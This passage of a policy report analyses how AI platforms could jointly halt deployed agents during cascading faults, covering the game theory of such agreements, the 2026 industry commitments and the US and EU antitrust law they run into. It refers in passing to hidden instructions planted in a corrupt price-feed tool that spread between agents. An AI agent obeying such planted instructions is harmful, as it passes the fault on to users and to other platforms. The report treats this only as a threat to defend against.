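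The bonds are part of a proposal for a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would name the threshold for acting, the action, and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Mengesha thinks this openness might greatly improve coordination even if the plans were not legally binding.

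Published plans would help most when a halt works only if every platform joins, because the main problem is then whether platforms trust each other to do so. If a halt can work without some of them, published plans would make free riding easier to see but wouldn't remove the motive for it, and the bonds would matter more.

### Whether platforms would keep their promise

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019), quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), describes the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem. All would gain from cooperating, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate" ("agent" here means a company or person, not an AI system). If that belief is mistaken, better information could change companies' behaviour. In the four-platform example, however,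 the belief is correct for a single event, because a platform that runs while the others halt gets 24 instead of 12. An agreement must therefore make a platform that defects worse off later.

Suppose the platforms agree to halt at every cascade, and to give up the agreement permanently if anyone keeps running. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the present value of one unit of profit at the next event. A platform that always halts can expect

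$$12 + 12\delta + 12\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-\delta}.$$

A platform that defects gets 24 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement therefore holds only if

$$\frac{12}{1-\delta} \ge 24, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

For the agreement to hold, each platform must value the next event at least half as much as the present one. Suppose it values profit a year away at 85% of profit today. If cascades come every four years, $\delta$ is $0.85^4$, or 0.52, and the agreement holds, but at every five years $\delta$ falls to 0.44 and it fails. If cascades came at random instead of regular intervals, the agreement would hold for an average gap of up to about six years, because the chance of an early cascade raises the expected value of the next event more than the chance of a late one lowers it.

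Frequent small disturbances support cooperation better than rare large ones, and an agreement that works for years may still fail in the worst crisis. When a typical cascade occurs every year, a platform that defects gives up future gains worth 68 today. Defecting in a typical cascade brings an extra 12, so the agreement holds. In a cascade six times as large, defecting would bring the platform an extra 72, more than the 68 it would lose, and the agreement would break.

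The threat to give up the agreement permanently is also hard to believe, because all four platforms would gain from reviving it. If the other three punished a defector by refusing to halt at the next event and then resumed the agreement, the defector would gain 12 now and lose 12 later, which benefits any company that prefers money sooner. If they refused to halt at the next two events, the agreement would hold only if cascades came at least slightly more often than once every three years.

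A bond could make up for a weak threat. If a platform forfeited 12 each time it broke the agreement, it would gain no more by defecting than by halting, even if there were never another cascade. If the platforms could also credibly threaten to end the agreement permanently, a forfeit of about 2.5 would be enough when cascades are five years apart.

The expectation of dealing with the same rivals again should deter companies less from breaking an agreement to slow AI development than from breaking one to damp cascades. Anthropic warns that a company that keeps developing while others pause "could inherit the lead". It might then be so far ahead that it no longer needed its rivals' cooperation. A platform that keeps running during an hour-long halt may win some customers, but it will face much the same rivals at the next cascade.

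### Hidden defection and companies outside the agreement

So far, everyone has known who defected. Let $q$ be the probability that the others detect a defection. The agreement then holds only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If the others detect half of all defections, each platform must value the next event at two thirds of the present one, so cascades would have to occur about every two and a half years. The bond would also have to double, from 12 to 24, to deter defection by itself.

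A platform would struggle to hide a service that was running normally. It could more easily label a large customer's routine work essential, report a mild throttle as a halt, or let customers reach the same model through a cloud company. These would each bring in less than the full 24, so they would be less tempting than the formula implies, but also harder to prove.

New companies weaken the agreement even if no member cheats. Suppose a fifth company stays outside and keeps its agents running whenever the four halt. It has too few agents to affect the damage noticeably, but customers can switch to it, so each halted platform loses its 3 in later business and nets 9 instead of 12. A member that defected would share the departing customers with the newcomer and get 19.5. For the agreement to hold, the platforms would then have to value the next event at about 54% of the present one. The agreement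 barely held when cascades came four years apart, so it would now fail at that interval.

Persuading every newcomer to join would not fully solve the problem. If eight equal platforms split the same activity, each would gain 6 from a joint halt and 19.25 from defecting. The agreement would hold only if cascades occurred at least once every 2.3 years or so. Each member would bear a smaller share of the damage it caused by running and have more halted rivals to take customers from.

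Agents running on downloadable models that customers host themselves would also be outside such an agreement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that one such model, China's Kimi K3, caught up with leading models in the summer of 2026. The agreement would reach more of these agents if tool registry operators joined, but members would still have little reason to halt for damage that fell mostly on outsiders.

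### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme that year, which they called coordinated pausing. In Felstead's account it works as follows:

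1. Developers or auditors test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Alaga and Schuett described several versions of a pausing scheme for AI developers. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the scheme. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In another, the developers sign a formal agreement to pause. More binding versions carry greater antitrust risk.

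A version for deployed agents would keep this sequence but change almost every part of it.

| Part of the scheme | Pausing development | Halting deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Several platforms detect the same fault in live activity |
| Who stops | The model's developer, then developers of similar models | Platforms whose agents use the faulty tool or exchange messages with agents that do |
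| Work during the stop | Researchers make the dangerous capability safe | Operators withdraw the tool and remove hidden instructions from agents' stored text |
| Condition for resuming | Models meet the safety thresholds | No new cases appear for a set time |
| Immediate cost to customers | They wait longer for a better model | They lose a service they are using |

People could run the 2023 scheme because tests and investigations take time, but in a cascade, software would have to send the alert and begin the halt within minutes. False alarms would then be more dangerous, because one faulty detector could stop agents on every platform before anyone checked the alert. Requiring reports from several platforms would reduce this risk but delay the halt.

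The version with a shared auditor seems to suit damping best. Each platform could send its measurements to the auditor without showing rivals which customers it served or what their agents were doing. The auditor could also spot a fault too faint to detect on any single platform. But every platform would depend on the auditor's judgement, and B would have to accept that a fault first found on A could stop B's agents. B would probably accept this more readily if the halt covered only agents that had used the price feed or received messages about it.

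### What companies promised in 2026

None of the main commitments AI companies made in 2026 requires them to halt customers' agents together. Most concern the development of new models, although some of the verification arrangements could also be used for damping.

Anthropic's June essay says that if there were reliable ways to check what other developers were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and the essay doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or pause. It also describes verification as especially difficult, because companies can hide training runs much more easily than governments can hide missile silos. The offer is useful mainly as a signal that Anthropic would not insist on being the last to stop. It covers frontier development, so customers' agents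 could keep running during a pause.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026), more than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. By a rough count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

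One objection in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* comes from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same point in September, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). This is the most serious form of the problem of companies outside the agreement. The objection is weaker against a one-hour halt of agents, though a foreign platform that kept running could still take customers and spread the fault.

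Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies' leaders "could just stop". OpenAI's pauses show that he is partly right, but the signers wanted a way to make others stop too. Other critics suspected large companies of using safety to keep out competitors. The Next Web says this motive is unproven, but the concern also applies to damping. If the largest platforms wrote the rules for joint halts, they could require monitoring that only they could afford.

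Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the statement as progress but thought it understated the danger. Some signers also had doubts. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signers' disagreements suggest that many would support having a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. An agreement to slow down cannot work unless the companies agree on what would trigger it.

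In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops to let them watch safety work from inside. Anthropic committed to this immediately and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to Huamani and Chan. Such evaluators could also check a platform's records after a joint halt, but only as long as the company consented. Amodei also wanted leading laboratories to agree on limits to the speed of progress. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

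Amodei later proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Unlike the June offer, this proposal has a recognisable trigger and a time limit. The White House adviser David Sacks called it regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The pause would apply to model development, not to customers' agents.

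OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish. The standards are internal to each company, so they do not give the six companies a shared trigger for a halt.

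The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, comes closest to covering deployed agents. Its text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to having ways "to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". The word "including" implies that the commitment also covers models serving customers. But the developers promised only to be able to shut models down. They did not say when they would do so, or agree to do it together.

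The signers also call for rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and to prepare collective responses, but they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared risk limits that could trigger action. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked effective means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

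The list of signers has changed since the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. If the signers did agree to halt their agents together, customers could still move to Google.

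The alerts could be useful before companies agree on halts. Platform A could warn B and C about the corrupt price feed without stopping any agents, which would avoid most of what makes platforms reluctant to halt. But A would have to admit quickly that something had gone wrong on its service, and OpenAI's late disclosures in 2026 suggest that companies may be slow to do so.

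## Antitrust limits on rivals jointly restricting service

If AI platforms agreed to halt their agents together, they would be competitors agreeing to stop selling a service for a time. US antitrust law treats such agreements with great suspicion, and customers as well as the government can sue over them. Most legal analysis of cooperation among AI companies concerns pacing AI development, so applying it to deployed agents often requires inference.

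### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without asking why the companies made them. Under the rule of reason, they examine an agreement's purpose and effects to decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh its harms. Most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration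 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Courts can also take a "quick look" when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would hurt customers.

The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose four platforms halt their agents for 15 minutes and prevent a blackout. Under the rule of reason, they could present evidence about the blackout and the court would have to weigh it, whereas under the per se rule that evidence would be irrelevant.

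The US Department of Justice can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust suits. A promise from the federal government not to sue would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

The four-platform example, in which each platform gained 12 from a joint halt, gives a sense of how much this risk could matter. Suppose a court values the interruption at 8 for each platform's customers and ignores the damage the halt spared them. Triple damages for all four groups of customers come to 96. US law makes each member of a conspiracy liable for the whole amount, with no general right to make the others contribute. A platform that expected to pay everything if the case went badly would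 join the halt only if it put the chance of losing below

$$\frac{12}{96} = 12.5\%.$$

If customers could recover only their actual losses of 32, the limit would rise to 37.5%.

### Why a joint halt looks like a cut in output

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which organises US college sport, once limited how many football games its members could sell to television. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits between rivals under the per se rule, because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

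A joint halt fits this description on its face, since platforms sell agents' work and would all agree to sell less of it. It may fit better than a pacing agreement, because it withdraws a service customers already use.

However, the Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA. Teams cannot play one another without agreeing on matters such as the size of the field, so some restraints were necessary for the product to exist. The Court weighed the television limits under the rule of reason and still struck them down. Felstead adds that courts may decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with the type of arrangement.

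Platforms could use the NCAA's argument where their agents work together. For a purchasing agent on platform B to negotiate with a supplier's agent on platform A, the two need shared rules about message formats and identity, and perhaps about what happens when one side starts spreading a fault. A halting rule might then be part of what makes the joint service reliable enough to sell. The argument would be much weaker for self-contained work, such as checking a contract, which B can sell without A's help. If courts accepted the argument, a halt limited to agents that exchange messages across platforms would be easier to defend than one that stopped every agent.

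### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead reads the Act as Congress's decision that competition produces better outcomes, and thinks courts are unlikely to accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

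Under the rule of reason, platforms would need to show that a halt benefited competition, for example by improving their products, and not only that it prevented harm. They could argue that a halt gives their customers a better service by keeping hidden instructions out of their agents. They would have more difficulty citing the benefit to households that avoid a blackout but buy nothing from any platform. Platforms already have the least reason to prevent damage to outsiders, and the law would worsen this problem by also giving them the least credit for preventing it.

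A short halt does differ from the engineers' rule, which was meant to permanently suppress price competition on every project. Platforms that stop for 15 minutes because of a measured fault still compete on price and quality for the rest of the year.

Felstead thinks antitrust law might similarly allow monitored pauses in AI development after a failed safety test. The risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more charitable than it was to the engineers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and he expects that risk to deter cooperation that courts would eventually have allowed.

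### Five ways to organise a halt

Felstead graded the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme by antitrust risk. The table combines his grades with his remarks on tacit coordination and standards bodies. He discusses only AI model development, so the last column is an inference.

| Design | Felstead on AI development | Likely position of a halt of deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
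| Unilateral halt | Little concern, because there is no agreement | The same |
| Parallel halts without agreement | Courts do not treat tacit coordination alone as a violation | The same, but suspicious if halting makes no sense for a platform acting alone |
| Shared technical standard | Rule of reason for standards bodies | Probably rule of reason if each platform decides for itself when to halt |
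| Separate contracts with a common auditor | More defensible than a direct agreement, but may still work like a joint limit on output | Stronger if each platform halts only for faults among its own agents |
| Binding joint halt | Considerable risk of per se condemnation | Similar risk, and a short duration helps only if the court weighs benefits |

A platform that stops its own agents for its own reasons has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. The risk rises if it makes its halt conditional on what rivals do. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", and it has used this power against companies that invited rivals to collude, even when the rivals did not accept. Platform A would therefore be safer announcing that it had stopped because a price feed was corrupt than that it would stop if B and C did.

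Felstead finds a similar boundary in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work). OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, and the resulting agreement might count as a limit on output.

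Several platforms may also halt at about the same time without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour was not enough to support the claim, since each company could have had its own reasons. B does not break section 1 if it sees that A has halted, checks its own agents and stops them too.

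Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel behaviour combined with other evidence, such as conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company acting alone. Whether a halt fits that description depends on the cascade. When a halt works only if every platform joins, the last of the four platforms gains 12 by halting and 9 by running, so it has an innocent reason to follow the others. In the basic example, a platform does better by running whatever the others do, so four simultaneous halts would be harder to explain without an agreement. The platforms could offer evidence of other motives, such as fear of liability or demands from customers. Still, independent halts are easiest to defend when platforms need the least help to cooperate.

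A shared technical standard could make independent halts more effective. It might define how to report a corrupt tool, how to measure the spread of a fault, and an error code that lets routing software distinguish a platform that has halted for safety from one that is busy. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the work of standards organisations under the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the government can also limit any damages to actual losses. But these protections cover the organisation, not the companies that take part in it.

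The same Act protects joint research ventures, but it excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a product or service. Felstead thinks this exclusion may leave development pauses unprotected. The exclusion would apply more clearly to a halt of deployed agents, which directly restricts the provision of a service. A standard would probably be safest if it specified how to halt and let each platform decide whether and when to do so. If platforms had to stop at a common threshold to keep a safety certificate, a court could well treat the standard as an agreement to halt together.

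Separate contracts with a common auditor would put some distance between the rivals, but would not be enough by themselves to rule out a conspiracy. Courts have found a single conspiracy where rivals each signed with the same intermediary on the understanding that the others would too, an arrangement lawyers call "hub and spoke". And if a fault on platform A obliges platform B to stop, one company's failure suppresses another's output, which is what worries Felstead about the pacing version. He thinks an independent auditor who applied objective tests, with no discretion, would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.

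For damping, the contracts could tie each halt to a platform's own exposure. The auditor would tell B that some of B's agents had called the corrupt price feed, and B would stop those agents. B would be responding to a fault in its own service, whatever was happening on A. This arrangement has a legal advantage but is slower, since the auditor would have to find the fault on B before B stopped anything.

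The binding joint halt carries the greatest risk because the platforms directly promise one another to stop supplying customers. The risk might be lower if the promise were a small part of a larger project, such as a common alert service. Federal guidelines issued in 2000 applied the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary for the benefits of a genuine joint project, even if the per se rule would otherwise have covered them. An agreement only to halt service would have no such project to support.

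### Terms that prove the agreement

Companies that fix prices usually hide it, so plaintiffs often struggle to prove that rivals agreed on anything. They would not have this difficulty with an effective agreement to halt. Felstead points out that a pause works through commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, which also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

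The same is true of damping. A written trigger would show a court what the platforms had agreed, and the auditor's records would show that they all cut their output together. A bond would show that each had promised its rivals to stop and expected to pay if it did not. The platforms could leave less evidence by relying on a vague understanding with no penalty. But then each could keep running while the others halted, which earns it 24 instead of 12 in the four-platform example.

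Detailed terms could help the platforms if a court applied the rule of reason, under which judges consider whether companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. A precise trigger and an automatic 15-minute expiry would be good evidence that the platforms had restricted service no more than necessary. A vague understanding would be harder to defend, although it would also be harder to prove. Under the per se rule, the platforms would lose before the court considered this evidence. A guarantee that the rule of reason applied might therefore make written agreements practical, even if the platforms could still lose.

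### The lawsuit over slower AI development

*Buist v. Anthropic* is the first major test of these rules. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

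The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an offer, and supportive replies from the other companies' leaders as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Stan, Sam Altman of OpenAI said two days later that his company would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint alleges that the agreement was proposed, accepted and confirmed in public.

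The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies, arguing that asking about legality shows they knew they were coordinating and that going ahead without an answer shows intent. If courts accepted this argument, companies might become reluctant to raise legal doubts in public, even though a careful company ought to raise them. The plaintiffs say they object to the companies acting without an antitrust exemption, not to companies asking the government for one or for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

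It is uncertain whether these statements amount to an agreement. Four executives can each favour slower development without promising one another anything, and *Twombly* requires more than similar behaviour. The statements quoted in press reports set no common speed, starting date or penalty. Lehane's may be the most damaging because it describes direct contact between rivals, but the companies could have worked together on safety tests without agreeing on the pace of development. If the case survives its early stages, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that settle whether there was an agreement.

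Stan notes that the complaint does not allege the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies control its safety. The court may therefore have to decide whether sincere concern for safety matters, and the answer will depend largely on which test it applies.

The latest reports of the case, from September, describe only its filing, and the companies had not responded to the Associated Press the day after the plaintiffs sued. A decision for the companies might not help platforms that want to halt together. If the court found that the executives had never agreed on anything, it would not need to consider how the law treats rivals who sign a contract. A decision that public expressions of support can form an agreement would make platforms wary of even discussing joint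 halts.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A waiver for conversations would let platforms design a joint halt, but it might not protect them when they carried it out.

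*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

A June 2026 House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would have covered damping as well as pacing. It would have created an antitrust exemption for companies that coordinate ways of "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use or development of AI to reduce certain security risks. The companies would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for the stated purpose. The government could still seek an injunction, and the exemption would not apply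 if either agency determined that the companies were restricting competition unreasonably.

This text would cover some cascades more clearly than others. The risks it lists include serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of people's ability to control or shut down an AI system. They also include malicious code in an AI component, if it creates a substantial risk of such consequences. A fault about to reach power companies would probably qualify, but a corrupt price feed that cost thousands of businesses a modest sum each might not.

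The prior notice requirement would be a further obstacle, because a cascade could spread within minutes. Platforms might file a standing plan in advance, but the amendment asks for details of the "specific" risk. It is unclear whether "a corrupt tool in a public registry" would be specific enough before anyone knew which tool was corrupt.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set AI policy. Law360 reports that the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to build defences against competitors. Hanley and Rao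 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

These suspicions are reasonable about pacing. Leading companies could use an agreed slowdown to protect their position, and customers might wait years for the products that competition would have brought. An hour-long halt offers less opportunity for this because every platform returns to the same market afterwards, though the rules for joining could still favour large companies. As for Ferguson's complaint, a company that asks for both regulation and an exemption may be sincere. It might want the exemption to cover cooperation until regulation arrives, or it might want both to shut out rivals, and the requests alone are not enough to tell which.

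The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November.

Their reasons varied. One expert wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought a standards organisation might handle safety within existing law. A third warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and a fourth doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption. At least one would have accepted an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

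The sharpest disagreement was over *Professional Engineers*. Several experts thought ordinary antitrust analysis could separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. One replied that this invites agencies and courts to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefits. That expert said the 1978 decision may forbid such weighing and that antitrust agencies have no expertise in measuring those benefits, but still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. The answers are anonymous and concern pacing, so they are better evidence of how specialists see the problem than of how a court would treat a halt.

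### What the agencies can offer without an exemption

A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before it carries out a plan. The department may say that it does not presently intend to challenge the plan, say that it will sue if the plan goes ahead, or decline to state its position. The FTC can give similar advice in an advisory opinion. These procedures should suit joint halts fairly well, since platforms could describe a halt's trigger, participants and maximum length long before a cascade began.

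A favourable business review letter would state only the department's current intention and would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided the procedure because the department might decline to answer, leaving them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation. Two of the Chamber's experts recommended the letters, though one had little confidence in the present agencies and the other asked for "prompt (!)" replies.

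The agencies could also issue general guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to do harm, such as projects whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the document in December 2024. Felstead reports that by late June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and that several submissions had asked for protection for safety cooperation among AI laboratories. He would like new guidelines to explain when an agreed pause would fall under the rule of reason.

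New guidelines for damping could not simply revive the 20% limit, because an effective agreement would need a very large combined market share. Leakage is lowest when nearly every platform joins a halt, and the four platforms in the example have the entire market. The guidelines would be more useful if they protected short halts that were based on a measured fault and ended automatically, however many platforms took part.

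Congress could write similar conditions into law. Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to let companies agree to restrict output in response to defined safety problems, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. His proposal is aimed at development pauses, but a 15-minute halt would meet a time limit more easily than most pauses in research. He also suggests further study of section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the President's approval and can give them a defence against antitrust claims.

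Platforms already have more freedom to share warnings than to halt together. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or ways of defending against one, for cybersecurity purposes. While the law remains in force (Congress has extended its expiry date), it would probably let A warn B and C about a hidden instruction that an attacker had planted in the price feed. It might not cover a figure that was wrong by accident, because there would be no attack. But even without the exemption, most sharing of safety incidents is unlikely to break antitrust law, according to Felstead. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

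US platforms can therefore cooperate with the least legal risk by sharing warnings promptly and then deciding independently whether to halt. This may be enough when a halt protects a platform's own customers, or when each platform gains by following the others. But a platform can still free ride when it would do better to read the warning and keep running.

### The European test

In the European Union, agreements between rivals to halt service fall under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production. Article 101(3) allows an exception for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only restrictions indispensable to those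 aims, and leave substantial competition in the market.

In principle, any type of agreement can qualify for this exception, so platforms could present their reasons for halting. But they would have to prove that the agreement meets all four conditions, which serious restrictions such as output limits seldom do. A brief halt with a precise trigger would be more likely to qualify as indispensable than an open-ended pause in development, and competition would resume as soon as the halt ended.

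Benefits to outsiders would also be difficult to count under EU rules. In discussing environmental agreements, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between rivals accept some benefits to society as a whole, but only if the consumers who bear the restriction largely overlap with the group that benefits or belong to it. An agreement that cost AI platforms' customers an hour's service to protect households elsewhere might not meet this condition. The companies would have to judge this themselves, since the EU no longer approves such agreements in advance.

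### When the law requires the halt

The antitrust problem changes if a statute or regulation requires every platform to halt at a set threshold, because each platform would then stop to comply with the law, without promising its rivals anything. Felstead concludes that obeying a binding mandate is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors", and that the problem would largely disappear. His example is a law that stops AI development when models reach dangerous capabilities, but the reasoning applies equally to a halt of deployed agents.

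Official encouragement would not give platforms the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices pointed out that government officials had known about their programme. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity. An official who telephoned four platforms might persuade them to halt, but could not protect them from their customers' lawsuits. Platforms would also take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to do more than a mandate required, for example by keeping their agents offline for an extra hour.

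A mandate would fully remove the antitrust risk only if it settled the details. If it told platforms to halt "when appropriate" and left them to negotiate the threshold, their negotiations could raise the same antitrust questions as a private agreement. The companies can lobby for such a law together, because US antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. In June 2026, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

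## Government rules that require every platform to damp

A law requiring every platform to halt would remove the antitrust problem. It would also prevent rivals from staying open and taking the halted platforms' customers, so the platforms in the four-platform example would all halt, and all gain, without having to trust one another. The law would bind newcomers too, whereas they could stay outside a private agreement.

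A private agreement also works only if cascades are frequent enough that platforms fear losing their rivals' future cooperation. A regulator can punish a single breach with a fine larger than the 12 that a platform gains by defecting, no matter how rare cascades are.

The best argument for a mandate is that it can prevent harm to outsiders. Platforms that bear only 40% of the damage have no reason to agree to a joint halt, but a government can take into account the households that would lose electricity. It would also need a larger fine, because a platform that disobeyed would keep service worth 8, gain later business worth 9, and suffer only 2 in extra damage, for a net gain of 15.

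Reid and colleagues also identify gaps in coordination that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. But a mistaken mandate does more harm than one platform's mistaken halt, because it stops every platform at once. Stock exchanges have dealt with this problem for years, and the United States and the European Union chose different solutions.

### How US exchanges came to pause together

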